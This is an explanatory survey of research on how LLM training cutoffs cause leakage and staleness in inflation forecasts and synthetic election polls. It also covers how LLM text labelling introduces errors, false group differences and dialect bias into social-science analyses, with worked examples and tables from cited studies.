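An LLM's knowledge stops at its training cutoff, which causes two opposite errors. When a test covers past events, the training text may already contain the answers, so the model appears more accurate than it is. Researchers call this leakage. When a question is about the present, the model answers from outdated information, which is known as staleness.

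Suppose a model is tested on 100 old poll questions. It has memorised the published results of 60 and misses the other 40 by 10 points on average, so its average error across the test is 4 points. On new questions its average error would be 10 points, or more if opinion has changed since the training cutoff.

The error to expect depends on the order of three dates: the model's cutoff, the researcher's query, and the outcome. The examples in the table are questions about US inflation for GPT-4 Turbo, whose cutoff is about April 2023.

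| Order of dates | Example | Leakage | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, cutoff, query | Asking in October 2025 about May 2022 | Likely | Little, since the training text covers the period |
| Cutoff, outcome, query | Asking in October 2025 about January 2024 | Only if the stated cutoff is wrong | Yes |
| Cutoff, query, outcome | Asking in May 2024 about May 2025 | Impossible | Yes |

Researchers can rule out leakage completely only by asking the question before the outcome exists. Such out-of-sample tests are rare because researchers have to wait for the result.

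### Hourly forecasts of US inflation

*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 Turbo in all three situations. From 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, the researchers asked the model every hour to forecast US consumer price inflation for the current month and the next twelve. The prompt gave the date and told the model not to use any later information. In October 2025, they sent almost the same prompt with dates from January 2019 to April 2024. The model had no internet access.

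For the current month, the team averaged GPT-4 Turbo's answers and compared the average with estimates that the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland updates daily. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, converted from the published squared errors. The ratio is GPT-4 Turbo's squared error divided by the Cleveland Fed's.

| Period | GPT-4 Turbo's error | Cleveland Fed's error | Ratio of squared errors | Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
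|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past dates before the cutoff | 0.47 | 0.31 | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| Past dates after the cutoff | 0.48 | 0.13 | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| Live, May 2024 to June 2025 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

GPT-4 Turbo was nearly as good as a specialist forecast for dates before the cutoff, but for later dates it was wrong more often than right about whether inflation had risen or fallen since the previous month. A researcher who tested only dates before the cutoff would have missed this drop in accuracy.

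Accuracy dropped at the cutoff, not at the switch to live questions. The drop probably combines both errors. For a date in 2021, the training text contained both the answer and the inflation figures for the preceding months, which a forecaster at the time could legitimately have used. For a date in 2024, it contained neither. The experiment can't show how much each contributed to the earlier accuracy.

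The ratios also make the live forecasts look worse than they were. In percentage points, GPT-4 Turbo's error was smallest in the live period, because inflation had become much steadier, but the Cleveland Fed's error fell by more. A typical miss of 0.28 points would be good enough for many purposes, though not for tracking month-to-month changes.

Each new set of forecasts for the year ahead started at about the same level as the last and ran parallel to it, regardless of how inflation had changed in between. A model with no new information would produce this pattern, but so would a forecaster with a firm view of the long-run trend. The live prompt also included a sample answer, "Jan2024: 3.2%", to show the format, and Alam and colleagues could not rule out that it influenced the forecasts.

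When asked for its sources, GPT-4 Turbo listed official statistics and Federal Reserve reports, although it couldn't look anything up. The sources it listed did not correlate significantly with its forecasts.

GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's latest model when the team set up the experiment in April 2024, but it is now very old. Researchers have run similar tests with newer models on other subjects. Vivalt's forecasts of experiments whose results appeared after the models' cutoffs clearly beat simple baselines, but live forecasts of the 2026 US elections were less successful.

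### Why a false date is not enough

Researchers usually test LLM forecasts on history by giving the model a past date and telling it to ignore everything later. They can't remove the later text from a trained LLM the way an economist can leave later data out of an ordinary statistical model, so the test relies on the model following the instruction.

Alam and colleagues found signs that GPT-4 Turbo did not always limit itself to information available at the date in the prompt. When the prompt was dated May 2021, 17.5% of its forecasts put US inflation in May 2022 at 8.6%. The actual rate was 8.5%. US inflation had not exceeded 5% in the ten years before May 2021, so a forecaster at that time would have had little reason to predict such a figure.

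The leak was only partial. Most forecasts for May 2022 were not 8.6%, and for dates between 2021 and 2023 the model generally predicted that inflation would fall. Partial leakage is hard to notice because the average of many answers can look like a real forecast even if some of them come from memory.

Alam and colleagues cite two studies that support this concern. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that instructions about dates do not prevent models from using later data. Both that study and *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) documented cases of models recalling published economic or financial figures perfectly.

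Some researchers check for leakage by giving the model a false date and asking about a major later event, such as an election result or the COVID-19 pandemic. If the model doesn't mention the event, they conclude that the false date works. But a model can easily recognise that the pandemic came after 2019, because its date appears in so much text, and is much less likely to recognise this about a particular monthly inflation figure.

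Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have an advantage over a real forecaster of the time, because later events also affect what a model learns about how the world works. For example, a model trained after 2022 may associate supply shortages with high inflation more strongly than anybody did in 2021.

Simulated elections have the same problem. Verasight describes a study by Yu and colleagues, published during the 2024 campaign, in which an LLM simulated the 2020 presidential election. The simulated state results correlated with the real ones at above 0.9, and the LLM predicted the right winner. Since the 2020 results are widely available online, this is weak evidence that the method could have predicted the 2024 election.

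### A cutoff just before the inflation surge

In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, Bank of England researchers Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) took advantage of the timing of GPT-3.5's training cutoff. The training text for their version ended in September 2021, shortly before UK inflation rose to levels not seen for decades. They checked the cutoff by asking the model questions about its knowledge.

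They then had it answer the February 2023 round of the Bank's quarterly survey of public attitudes to inflation. Each synthetic respondent had the age, income, housing, region and other characteristics of one of the survey's 4,472 real participants. One version of the prompt contained only this profile, while the other also included recent price rises of 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafés, 88% for energy and 5% for everything else.

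| Average answer | People | GPT-3.5, profile only | GPT-3.5, with current prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the past year | 8.6% | 2.7% | 9.4% |
| Inflation expected in one year | 5.1% | 3.5% | 6.1% |
| Inflation expected in two years | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Inflation expected in five years | 3.9% | 3.3% | 5.4% |

When the prompt didn't include current prices, GPT-3.5 described the low inflation of the years before its training cutoff. Adding four numbers for current prices brought its estimate of past inflation close to both the public's estimate and the official rate of 9.2%.

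But the answer could almost be calculated from those numbers. Weighting each price rise by the item's share of household spending gives 9.9% without an LLM. The longer-term expectations are a harder test, because the model had to predict how long the surge would last. People expected it to fade within two years, while the model predicted inflation of well over 5% five years later. For expectations two and five years ahead, GPT-3.5's answers were closer to the public's when it wasn't given the current prices.

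The current prices did not help the model predict individuals' answers either. The correlation between synthetic and real answers about past inflation was about zero. The spread of the synthetic answers was realistic, but mainly because Anesti and colleagues had raised the temperature to 1.5, which adds randomness.

Anesti and colleagues also found that a model's stated cutoff can be misleading. When the prompt didn't include current prices, the average inflation that OpenAI's models reported was about 3 percentage points higher for each year later the model was released. This included models with the same official cutoff of September 2021. They suspect that later training based on users' preferences exposed these models to newer information. If so, a model may already have seen the answers to a test on events shortly after its stated cutoff.

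### Synthetic polls of the 2026 midterms

Several teams used the US midterm elections in November 2026 to test synthetic polls on results that did not yet exist. Verasight finalized its forecasts for 14 Senate races five weeks before the vote, and they did worse than polling averages.

For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 profiles from a table of 21 million population cells. It had adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's national figures on party identification in 2026. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, then estimated how likely each profile was to vote for each party's candidate. Verasight compared the results with preliminary returns and with polling averages from the day it fixed its forecasts.

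| | Synthetic forecast | Polling average |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error left after removing the average lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two because squared error is the square of the average lean plus the variation around it. About two thirds of the gap in squared error comes from the synthetic forecasts' stronger lean towards Republicans.

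Outdated profiles could explain part of this lean. They reflected the 2024 electorate, which elected Donald Trump, and a synthetic respondent who mostly repeats a 2024 vote will miss any later swing. That swing was large. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats gained nine seats and won a 56–44 majority.

The groups that the synthetic forecasts got most wrong fit this explanation. Compared with CNN's Voter Poll, GPT-6-sol's errors were largest for young voters, independents who leaned towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. Past votes and party loyalty are little help in predicting how these people will vote, so the model had to rely more on its knowledge of the current mood. The model got the direction of most differences between groups right (correlation 0.79) but made them too small, as in Verasight's earlier national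 test.

### How much 14 races can show

The difference between 9 and 10 correct winners is almost no evidence that one method is more accurate. The difference in error is also weak evidence. If the two methods were equally accurate and their errors were independent, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about a third of the time.

But the errors were not independent. All 14 races took place on the same day under the same president, and a national swing pushes most states in the same direction. In this respect the test is closer to one election than to 14. In a year when Republicans beat expectations, a method that leans Republican would have looked accurate. However, both methods forecast the same races, so a race-by-race comparison could detect a smaller difference than the simple calculation suggests.

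*A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) reports that real polls also understated the Democrats' lead. Stevenson compared five pollsters' final surveys in up to six of the closest Senate races. The average miss ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat. These are plain averages of the misses in final polls, so they are not directly comparable with Verasight's figures. Still, they suggest that a synthetic forecast could be more accurate than a poor pollster's survey and much less accurate than a good one's.

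To its credit, Verasight made its forecasts before the election. It also generated answers to questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, before the results were published. This will allow another test free of leakage.

### A synthetic poll that leaned the other way

Political scientists at the universities of Amsterdam and Oxford made the opposite error in *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), which simulated one week of polling for the elections to the House of Representatives. Their synthetic respondents had biographies and memories of important events, and some were also exposed to current news. The model went through several steps, based on research into how people answer survey questions, to determine whether each respondent would vote and for whom. The team then weighted the results to represent each district and the country.

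The poll put Democrats 18.7 points ahead, compared with 8.7 points in the polling average. Adding the biographies, memories and news to a version based on demographics alone had moved the result in the right direction, towards the Democrats, but much too far.

The 10-point gap probably overstates the synthetic poll's error, since the polls were too low. Verasight (2026), in an article promoting polls that used its own data, reports that the final polling averages missed the national House vote by more than 4 points. If the true lead was around 13 points, the synthetic poll was still about 6 points too high, a somewhat larger error than the polls made.

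Of these two synthetic polls of the same elections, one leaned towards Republicans and the other towards Democrats. The direction probably depends on how a team builds its profiles and prompts as well as on the model, so a pollster can't safely correct a poll by subtracting a standard amount of "left-wing bias".

### Opinions about recent events

Outdated knowledge also affects surveys between elections. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026), Pew's report on its digital twins, examines "timely and topical" questions separately from others. This makes sense because a model may accurately reproduce long-standing views on abortion but have no information about last week's scandal.

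Morris and colleagues say GPT-5.4 made a large error on the Venezuela question because the US strike happened after the model was trained. The question described the strike but not how much coverage it got.

The city council's survey could run into either problem. If a new tram line opened last month, the council can say so in the prompt. But the model won't learn from this that the trams have been late every morning and that residents have become angry about public transport. Someone would have to find that out first, probably by asking residents.

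### Putting current information in the prompt

The Bank of England test shows that adding current information to the prompt can work very well, but other attempts have failed. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten Bing search results to their prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's inflation forecasts moved more but did not reliably become more accurate. One plausible reason is that the Bank's researchers chose four figures directly relevant to the question, whereas a search also returns old articles, other people's forecasts and irrelevant details.

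In Verasight's June 2026 test, the results got worse on most questions when the synthetic respondents were given a research brief on current events. According to Morris and colleagues, the model treated the brief, and the national opinion it inferred from the brief, as instructions for how every respondent should answer. The synthetic respondents became more alike, whatever their profiles.

Some people follow the news closely, some see only headlines from outlets they agree with, and many miss a story altogether, so giving synthetic respondents different news would be more realistic than giving them all the same brief. Jonaitis and colleagues tried something similar by randomly assigning some synthetic respondents to base their judgement on news. These respondents favoured Democrats more than those without news did, although the difference was very uncertain. The overall result was too favourable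 to Democrats, so the news may have made the error larger.

Current polls are the most useful information to add, but they also make the simulation less necessary. Two weeks before the midterms, Wheeler (2026) informally tested ten chatbots in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, telling them to consult polls, betting markets and Wheeler's own election model. All ten correctly predicted that Democrats would win the Senate. Without this information, six predicted that Republicans would keep it. The ten correct predictions were not independent, because the chatbots had read much the same sources. A reader of those sources could have reached the same conclusion without a chatbot.

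Shifting the answers halfway towards a direct estimate of national opinion helped on recent events in Verasight's test, but this adjustment has a similar drawback, because it corrects the total without adding information about who holds which opinion. Fine-tuning the model on recent survey answers could add that information, but Morris and colleagues point out that it requires a new survey about each new event, which is what the synthetic sample was supposed to replace.

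### Models with an earlier cutoff

Using a model whose training text ends before the outcome prevents leakage better than giving a model a false date. He et al. (2025) proposed "chronologically consistent" LLMs for predicting share prices, each trained only on text available up to a certain date. A researcher could forecast 2020 with a model whose training text ends in 2019, then forecast 2021 with one whose text ends in 2020.

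Models good enough to simulate a survey tend to be recent, with training data that already covers the events a researcher would like to test them on. Anesti and colleagues tried six open models of up to 30 billion parameters with training cutoffs early enough for their inflation test. All six had problems, such as poor answers or failure to follow instructions, though larger and instruction-trained models had fewer.

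A newer model may also fail where an older one succeeded. It may be more capable, but further training may have made its answers less varied or more agreeable. A date-limited model is therefore more useful for testing a general method, such as using richer profiles to improve forecasts, than for certifying a particular commercial product.

Another option, proposed by Engelberg and colleagues (2025), is to mask identifying details in the text given to the model, so that the case is harder to recognise. A question about "a large retailer" is harder to match to a memorised share price than one that names the company. Masking is less suitable for public opinion research, where the questions are often about those details. For example, a question about how voters feel about a president has to make it fairly clear which president it means.

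None of these methods makes a model's knowledge more current. A model trained on nothing written after 2019 may allow a fair test of forecasting, but it is a poor choice for simulating people in 2026.

### Newer models

Switching to a newer model shortens the recent period missing from the training data. This should help with lasting changes, such as a new government or a war that has gone on for a year. It can't help with events after the newest model's training cutoff, and election campaigns, price shocks and scandals often develop faster than companies release models.

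Old tests are also easier for newer models, because a later training cutoff puts more past surveys and elections in the training text. If GPT-6 reproduces a 2024 survey better than GPT-4 Turbo did, it may be better at simulating people, or the results may have been in its training text. Comparisons between generations of models are fair only on outcomes later than the newest model's cutoff.

More recent training text can introduce a new bias. When the prompt contained no current prices, the later OpenAI models in the Bank of England study gave higher inflation figures, even though official UK inflation had fallen from 9.2% in February 2023 to 3.8% a year later. One likely reason is that people had written so much about the surge. Text about a crisis keeps accumulating after it has passed, so a model may describe the period people wrote about most instead of the latest one.

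### Comparing groups instead of levels

Leaked answers and outdated knowledge do less damage when a researcher compares groups, because subtracting one group's result from another's removes any error they share, as it does in a simulated experiment. This works only if the leaked or missing information shifts every group by the same amount. A model that has memorised a figure of 8.6% might give it for every profile, which erases the difference between groups, or only for profiles that sound well informed, which creates a difference that doesn't exist. The effect of outdated knowledge can be just as uneven. In the 2026 elections, the model's estimates were further off for young people and non-voters than for committed partisans.

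The table uses the Bank of England's data to check whether GPT-3.5 reproduces differences between groups of people. It shows group differences in reported inflation over the past year, with GPT-3.5 given current prices in the prompt and run at a temperature of 0. The figures for people and GPT-3.5 are adjusted for other characteristics. The last column shows differences in the inflation these groups actually experienced, based on official statistics.

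| Comparison | People | GPT-3.5 | Official statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners with a mortgage, compared with council tenants | −0.1 | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| Incomes above £45,000, compared with under £10,000 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Aged 65 to 75, compared with 16 to 24 | +4.9 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The differences by housing and income in GPT-3.5's answers were closer to the official statistics than to what people said. The model also missed that older people reported much higher inflation than young people did. Anesti and colleagues connect this to research suggesting that people's memories of past inflation affect their expectations. GPT-3.5's answers might help researchers estimate the inflation that different households experience, but they are less reliable for learning what the public believes, even though leakage played little part in this test.

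### Why HouseholdBench shows no drop

HouseholdBench, which tests predictions of households' spending, work and expectations, found that models did about as well after their training cutoffs as before. Its design removes most of the reasons for a drop in performance, which may explain why its results differ from those of the inflation studies.

The prompts give the model current economic figures, so it doesn't have to rely on its training data for the state of the economy. The same was true of GPT-3.5 in the Bank of England study once it was given the four price figures. The prompts also include the household's earlier answers, which already reflect much of what has changed in the household's life.

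Leaked answers probably also raised accuracy less before the cutoff. A model can memorise the national inflation rate because newspapers and websites report it often, but they do not report how much one anonymous household in a survey spent on food. If a model could not have memorised the answers from before its cutoff, its accuracy will not fall afterwards for lack of memorised answers.

The absence of a drop therefore shows that models can use current information when they have it, not that they know about the present. It is also weak evidence of how they would handle sudden changes. If a new tax or a bank failure made households behave differently from last quarter, their earlier answers would be out of date too, and the model would have to infer the event's effect from a description of it.

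## Labelling texts for research

An LLM used as a labeller classifies texts that real people wrote, so it does not have to predict anyone's opinion. But researchers usually use the labels as data for further analysis, such as comparing two groups, and small labelling errors can change the result.

### The procedure

Suppose the council has received 20,000 written comments on its plan to close the centre to cars. It wants to know what share of them are hostile, and whether drivers write more hostile comments than other residents. The work has six steps:

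1. Write a codebook that defines "hostile", lists signs for and against, and explains what to do with difficult cases such as sarcasm.
2. Draw a few hundred comments at random and have at least two people label them independently. If they disagree because a rule is unclear, rewrite the rule and label a new sample.
3. Turn the codebook into a prompt. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recommend always using the same order: the task and source of the texts, the definition and signs of each category, rules for borderline cases, the answer format, and finally any examples.
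4. Compare the model's labels with people's labels on comments that nobody used to improve the codebook or the prompt.
5. If the match is good enough, label the remaining comments with the same model version, prompt and settings.
6. Analyse the labels, allowing for the errors found in step 4.

Using several models can save work in step 2. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found that LLMs disagree with each other most on the texts that people also disagree about, so these are the best texts to review when improving the codebook. Step 4 still needs a random sample, because a sample of difficult texts would make the model look worse than it is.

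### Comparisons with human coders

In an early study by Gilardi and colleagues of 6,183 tweets and news articles, ChatGPT's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than that of crowd-workers. Each label cost less than $0.003, so labelling the council's 20,000 comments would have cost under $60. ChatGPT also gave the same label on repeated runs more often than two trained coders agreed with each other, though consistent labels can still be wrong.

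Newer comparisons often measure agreement instead of accuracy, since trained coders make mistakes too. The simplest measure is the percentage of texts on which two coders agree, but this is misleadingly high when a category is rare. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two coders each call 10 of 100 comments hostile, but only 6 comments are labelled hostile by both. They disagree on 8 comments. If they had assigned their labels at random, they would have disagreed on about 18, so alpha is 1 − 8/18 = 0.56, even though they agree on 92% of comments. If each had called half of the comments hostile, the same 92% agreement would give an alpha of 0.84.

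Nakamura and colleagues used this measure to compare people and LLMs on 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The labellers were the three authors, all doctoral students, and 13 LLMs, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5. All of them used the same codebooks. The table shows the average alpha, with the studies split by how well the students agreed with each other.

| Agreement | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
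|---|---|---|
| Between students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Between students and LLMs (without Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The LLMs agreed with the students about as much as the students agreed with each other. The 165 crowd-workers, who labelled 20 texts from each study, agreed with the students much less.

The students had no training or practice on these tasks, so the result shows that LLMs can match careful people who have just read the codebook. Members of a trained team would probably agree with each other more. For one study, a clearer codebook raised agreement between the students from 0.27 to 0.64. Several LLMs reached similar levels, but two small ones got worse with the longer instructions.

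Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that researchers train on human-labelled examples, still beats leading LLMs on many labelling tasks. RoBERTa is a sensible baseline for anyone who already has enough human labels to train it.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

A very accurate labeller can still give the wrong percentage. Suppose 10% of the comments are hostile. The model catches 90% of the hostile comments and correctly rejects 95% of the others. For 1,000 comments, this gives:

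| | Labelled hostile | Labelled not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not hostile | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The model labels 945 of the 1,000 comments correctly, an accuracy of 94.5%, but it labels 13.5% as hostile when the true share is 10%. A third of the comments it labels hostile are harmless. Harmless comments outnumber hostile ones nine to one, so even a low error rate among them produces many false positives.

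Labelling errors can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose these figures apply to residents who don't drive. Drivers write hostile comments at the same rate, but they swear more, and the model correctly labels only 90% of their harmless comments. Of every 1,000 drivers' comments, it then labels 180 as hostile (90 hostile and 90 harmless), or 18%. The council would see a gap of 4.5 percentage points between drivers and other residents, although the true rates are equal.

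Labelling more comments makes this worse, because the false gap becomes more statistically significant. With 2,000 comments per group, the gap is almost four standard errors wide. A small check by hand would probably miss the problem. Checking 100 comments from each group would, on average, turn up about 9 false alarms for drivers and 4 or 5 for the others, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

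Something similar may have happened in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which looked for anti-immigrant comments on German parties' TikTok videos. All four LLM labellers found a higher share under the videos of the centre-right CDU/CSU (25 to 38%) than under those of the far-right AfD (22 to 30%). Crowd-workers who labelled 5,000 of the comments found similar shares for all parties (19 to 26%) and did not put the CDU/CSU ahead of the AfD. CDU/CSU videos often deal with migration policy, so the LLMs may have mistaken some comments about migration for hostility to migrants.

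### What labelling errors do to a regression

If the error rates are the same in every group, they make real differences look smaller. The true gap is multiplied by

share of positives caught + share of negatives correctly rejected − 1.

With the original error rates this is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 17.

The loss can be larger when the label is used to explain something else. Suppose hostile comments get 10 replies on average and other comments get 4. If only two thirds of the comments labelled hostile are hostile, that group averages 8 replies. The group labelled not hostile averages 4.1, because it includes a few hostile comments. The estimated difference is then 3.9 replies instead of 6.

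Shrinkage of this kind at least makes researchers too cautious, but if error rates differ between groups, the regression can show a difference that does not exist, hide a real one or reverse it. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) notes that choosing an LLM therefore also means choosing a pattern of errors. In tests on three datasets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the choice of labeller could change the sign of a regression coefficient.

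LLM labels can also exaggerate real relationships. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) examined how a news article's tone towards a topic relates to the political leaning readers see in it. On partisan topics, the effects estimated from LLM labels had the same direction as those from human labels but were consistently larger. Training the models on human labels brought the estimates close to the human ones.

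### How often LLM labels lead to the wrong conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They had 18 LLMs repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, on topics including ideology, hate speech, misinformation and humour, with five to seven prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

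For each hypothesis, the researchers ran the same regression on the human labels and on the LLM labels. They counted the LLM result as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or showed one in the opposite direction.

| Labels from | Wrong conclusions overall | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
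|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses for which the human labels show a difference and those for which they don't. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 41% on average.

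These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the LLM labels give 0.06, the LLM result counts as wrong, although the two are almost the same. Some differences that were not significant with the human labels may also be real. But Baumann and colleagues report that the error rates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results, and that errors were also common when p-values were far from the 0.05 threshold. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better. Increasing model size alone helped only up to a point, as the step from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the table shows.

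The risk was highest when p-values were close to 0.05, where error rates approached 70%. It also varied greatly by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for ideology, factual accuracy and framing with some models. More accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but one task had a 50% error rate despite a weighted F1 of 0.93. (The council's model would score 0.95 on this measure, which gives common categories more weight.)

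The style of the prompt, meaning whether it was short or detailed and whether it contained examples, accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the researchers could explain. However, two prompts in the same style can lead to different mistakes, and no style is reliably safer.

Researchers can therefore easily get a desired result on purpose. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94% of cases. The choice of combination could also hide real differences in 98% of cases and reverse them in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, false differences were possible in about 70% of cases. A reader who sees only the final prompt cannot tell how many others the researcher tried.

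Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting the results of every combination tested. Cummins recommends much the same for synthetic samples. Correcting the estimates with human labels, for example by design-based supervised learning, led to fewer false differences but more missed real ones.

### The alternative annotator test

Before replacing human coders, a researcher can test whether the model does about as well as they do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a method that needs at least three coders and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts:

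1. Leave out one coder.
2. For each text, check whether the LLM or the missing coder agrees better with the remaining coders. Ties count in favour of both.
3. Calculate the share of texts on which the LLM did at least as well as the coder, and the share on which the coder did at least as well as the LLM.
4. Subtract an allowance from the coder's share, because human labels cost more. The suggested allowance is 20 points for experts, 15 for trained coders and 10 for crowd-workers.
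5. Test whether the LLM's share is significantly higher than the coder's reduced share. If so, the LLM "wins" against that coder.
6. Repeat this for every coder, correcting for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three trained coders, Anna, Ben and Carla, each label the same 100 comments.

| Coder left out | LLM agrees better | Coder agrees better | Tie | LLM at least as good | Coder at least as good | Coder minus allowance |
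|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 12 | 80 | 88% | 92% | 77% |
| Ben | 6 | 9 | 85 | 91% | 94% | 79% |
| Carla | 5 | 17 | 78 | 83% | 95% | 80% |

The LLM clearly beats Anna and Ben. Its 3-point lead over Carla is too small to be significant with 100 comments. It passes because it beats two of the three coders.

But the LLM agreed with the other coders less than each coder did, and it passed only because of the allowance. With an allowance of 10 points, it would have lost to all three. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, almost all LLMs failed with an allowance below 5 points, and almost all passed with an allowance above 30. Researchers should therefore choose the allowance before they see the results, and report it.

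With the suggested allowances, at least one of six LLMs passed the test on each of nine datasets, out of ten in total. The datasets ranged from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions, and the LLMs are all now old. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt usually helped.

The basic test is also weak when some categories are rare. In one dataset, 89% of the summaries had a typical expert rating of 5 out of 5 for consistency, so a program that always answered 5 would pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting the texts so that each category counts equally.

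The original test works best when the same people label every text, but *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not require this. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each text, replaces one of them with the LLM's label, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. About 100 texts are often enough, and LLMs passed about half of the tests on real data.

Passing the test does not guarantee that a study's conclusions will be right, as Baumann and colleagues found when they compared the original test with their own results. The test measures how well the LLM agrees with people overall, while a false gap between groups depends on which comments the LLM mislabels. The council could reduce this risk by running the test separately on comments from drivers and from other residents.

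### Categories on which people disagree

Labellers still disagree about some texts, however clear the codebook is. In one study that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, pairs of students labelling emotive rhetoric agreed on only 53% of texts, no better than chance. For ambiguous texts, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of forcing a choice. If 100 of 1,000 comments could reasonably be labelled either hostile or not hostile, and 120 of the other 900 are hostile, the share of hostile comments is between 12% and 22%. If the ranges for two groups do not overlap, the ambiguous comments cannot change which group is more hostile.

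Disagreement can also reflect who the coders are. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, in which coders with more racist views were less likely to label anti-Black language as toxic. A better definition of "toxic" might reduce such differences, but whoever writes it would also have to decide whose judgement counts.

When people disagree about how to label a text, a single label from an LLM hides that disagreement from the researcher. Suppose 60% of cyclists and 20% of drivers find a certain kind of comment offensive. A model that always labels it "not offensive" matches the view of most drivers but not of most cyclists. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that LLM labellers tend to agree with each other more than people do, so using several models may not reveal the disagreement. Researchers can mistake the models' agreement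 for reliability when it hides a real difference of opinion among people.

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, instead estimate how each demographic group would label the texts. Their method combines LLM labels with a small number of human ones, and collects more human labels from the groups whose labels the LLM predicts worst. In tests on politeness and offensiveness, this gave better estimates for those groups than spreading the human labels evenly. The council might learn, for example, that cyclists find 15% of the comments offensive and drivers 8%, which is more informative than a single figure.

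### Political and dialect bias

The direction of political bias in labels can vary. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six tasks and found that some avoided labelling texts as harmful, while others applied the label too often. When labelling political positions, all three moved strong judgements towards neutral, which could make opposing parties look closer together than they are.

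The evidence on dialect is more consistent. According to *Harm Is Behavioural*, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labelled offensive by older classifiers. Part of the problem came from human coders, who labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when told the likely dialect.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 LLMs on 35 pairs of texts with the same content in different dialects. On average, the models labelled the African American English versions toxic 9 percentage points more often than the standard English ones, angry 15 points more often, and professional in tone 77 points less often. The difference in toxicity is twice the false gap in the council example.

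In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in short biographies, and the effects were much smaller. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more aggressive, but only by about 1 point on average. The models also rated these people as slightly more hireable, perhaps because developers have trained models to avoid discrimination in hiring. Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and ethnic group showed a statistically significant difference, so names seem to be a minor problem for most studies, unlike dialect.

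Researchers can check for such biases using Törnberg's method of rewriting some of the texts in another dialect, or changing the names, and seeing whether the labels change. This is a better check than comparing LLM labels with a few hundred human ones, which may not reveal the biases, especially if the coders share them.

These tests used American names and English texts. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) notes that researchers know much less about bias in languages with little training text.

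### Labels that age

Language changes after a model's knowledge cutoff. *Hatevolution* (2025) points out that some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that "ice" can now mean a petrol or diesel vehicle. A model that does not know about such changes may mislabel texts. If hostile writers keep inventing new words, the model will miss more of them each year, and hostility will appear to fall.

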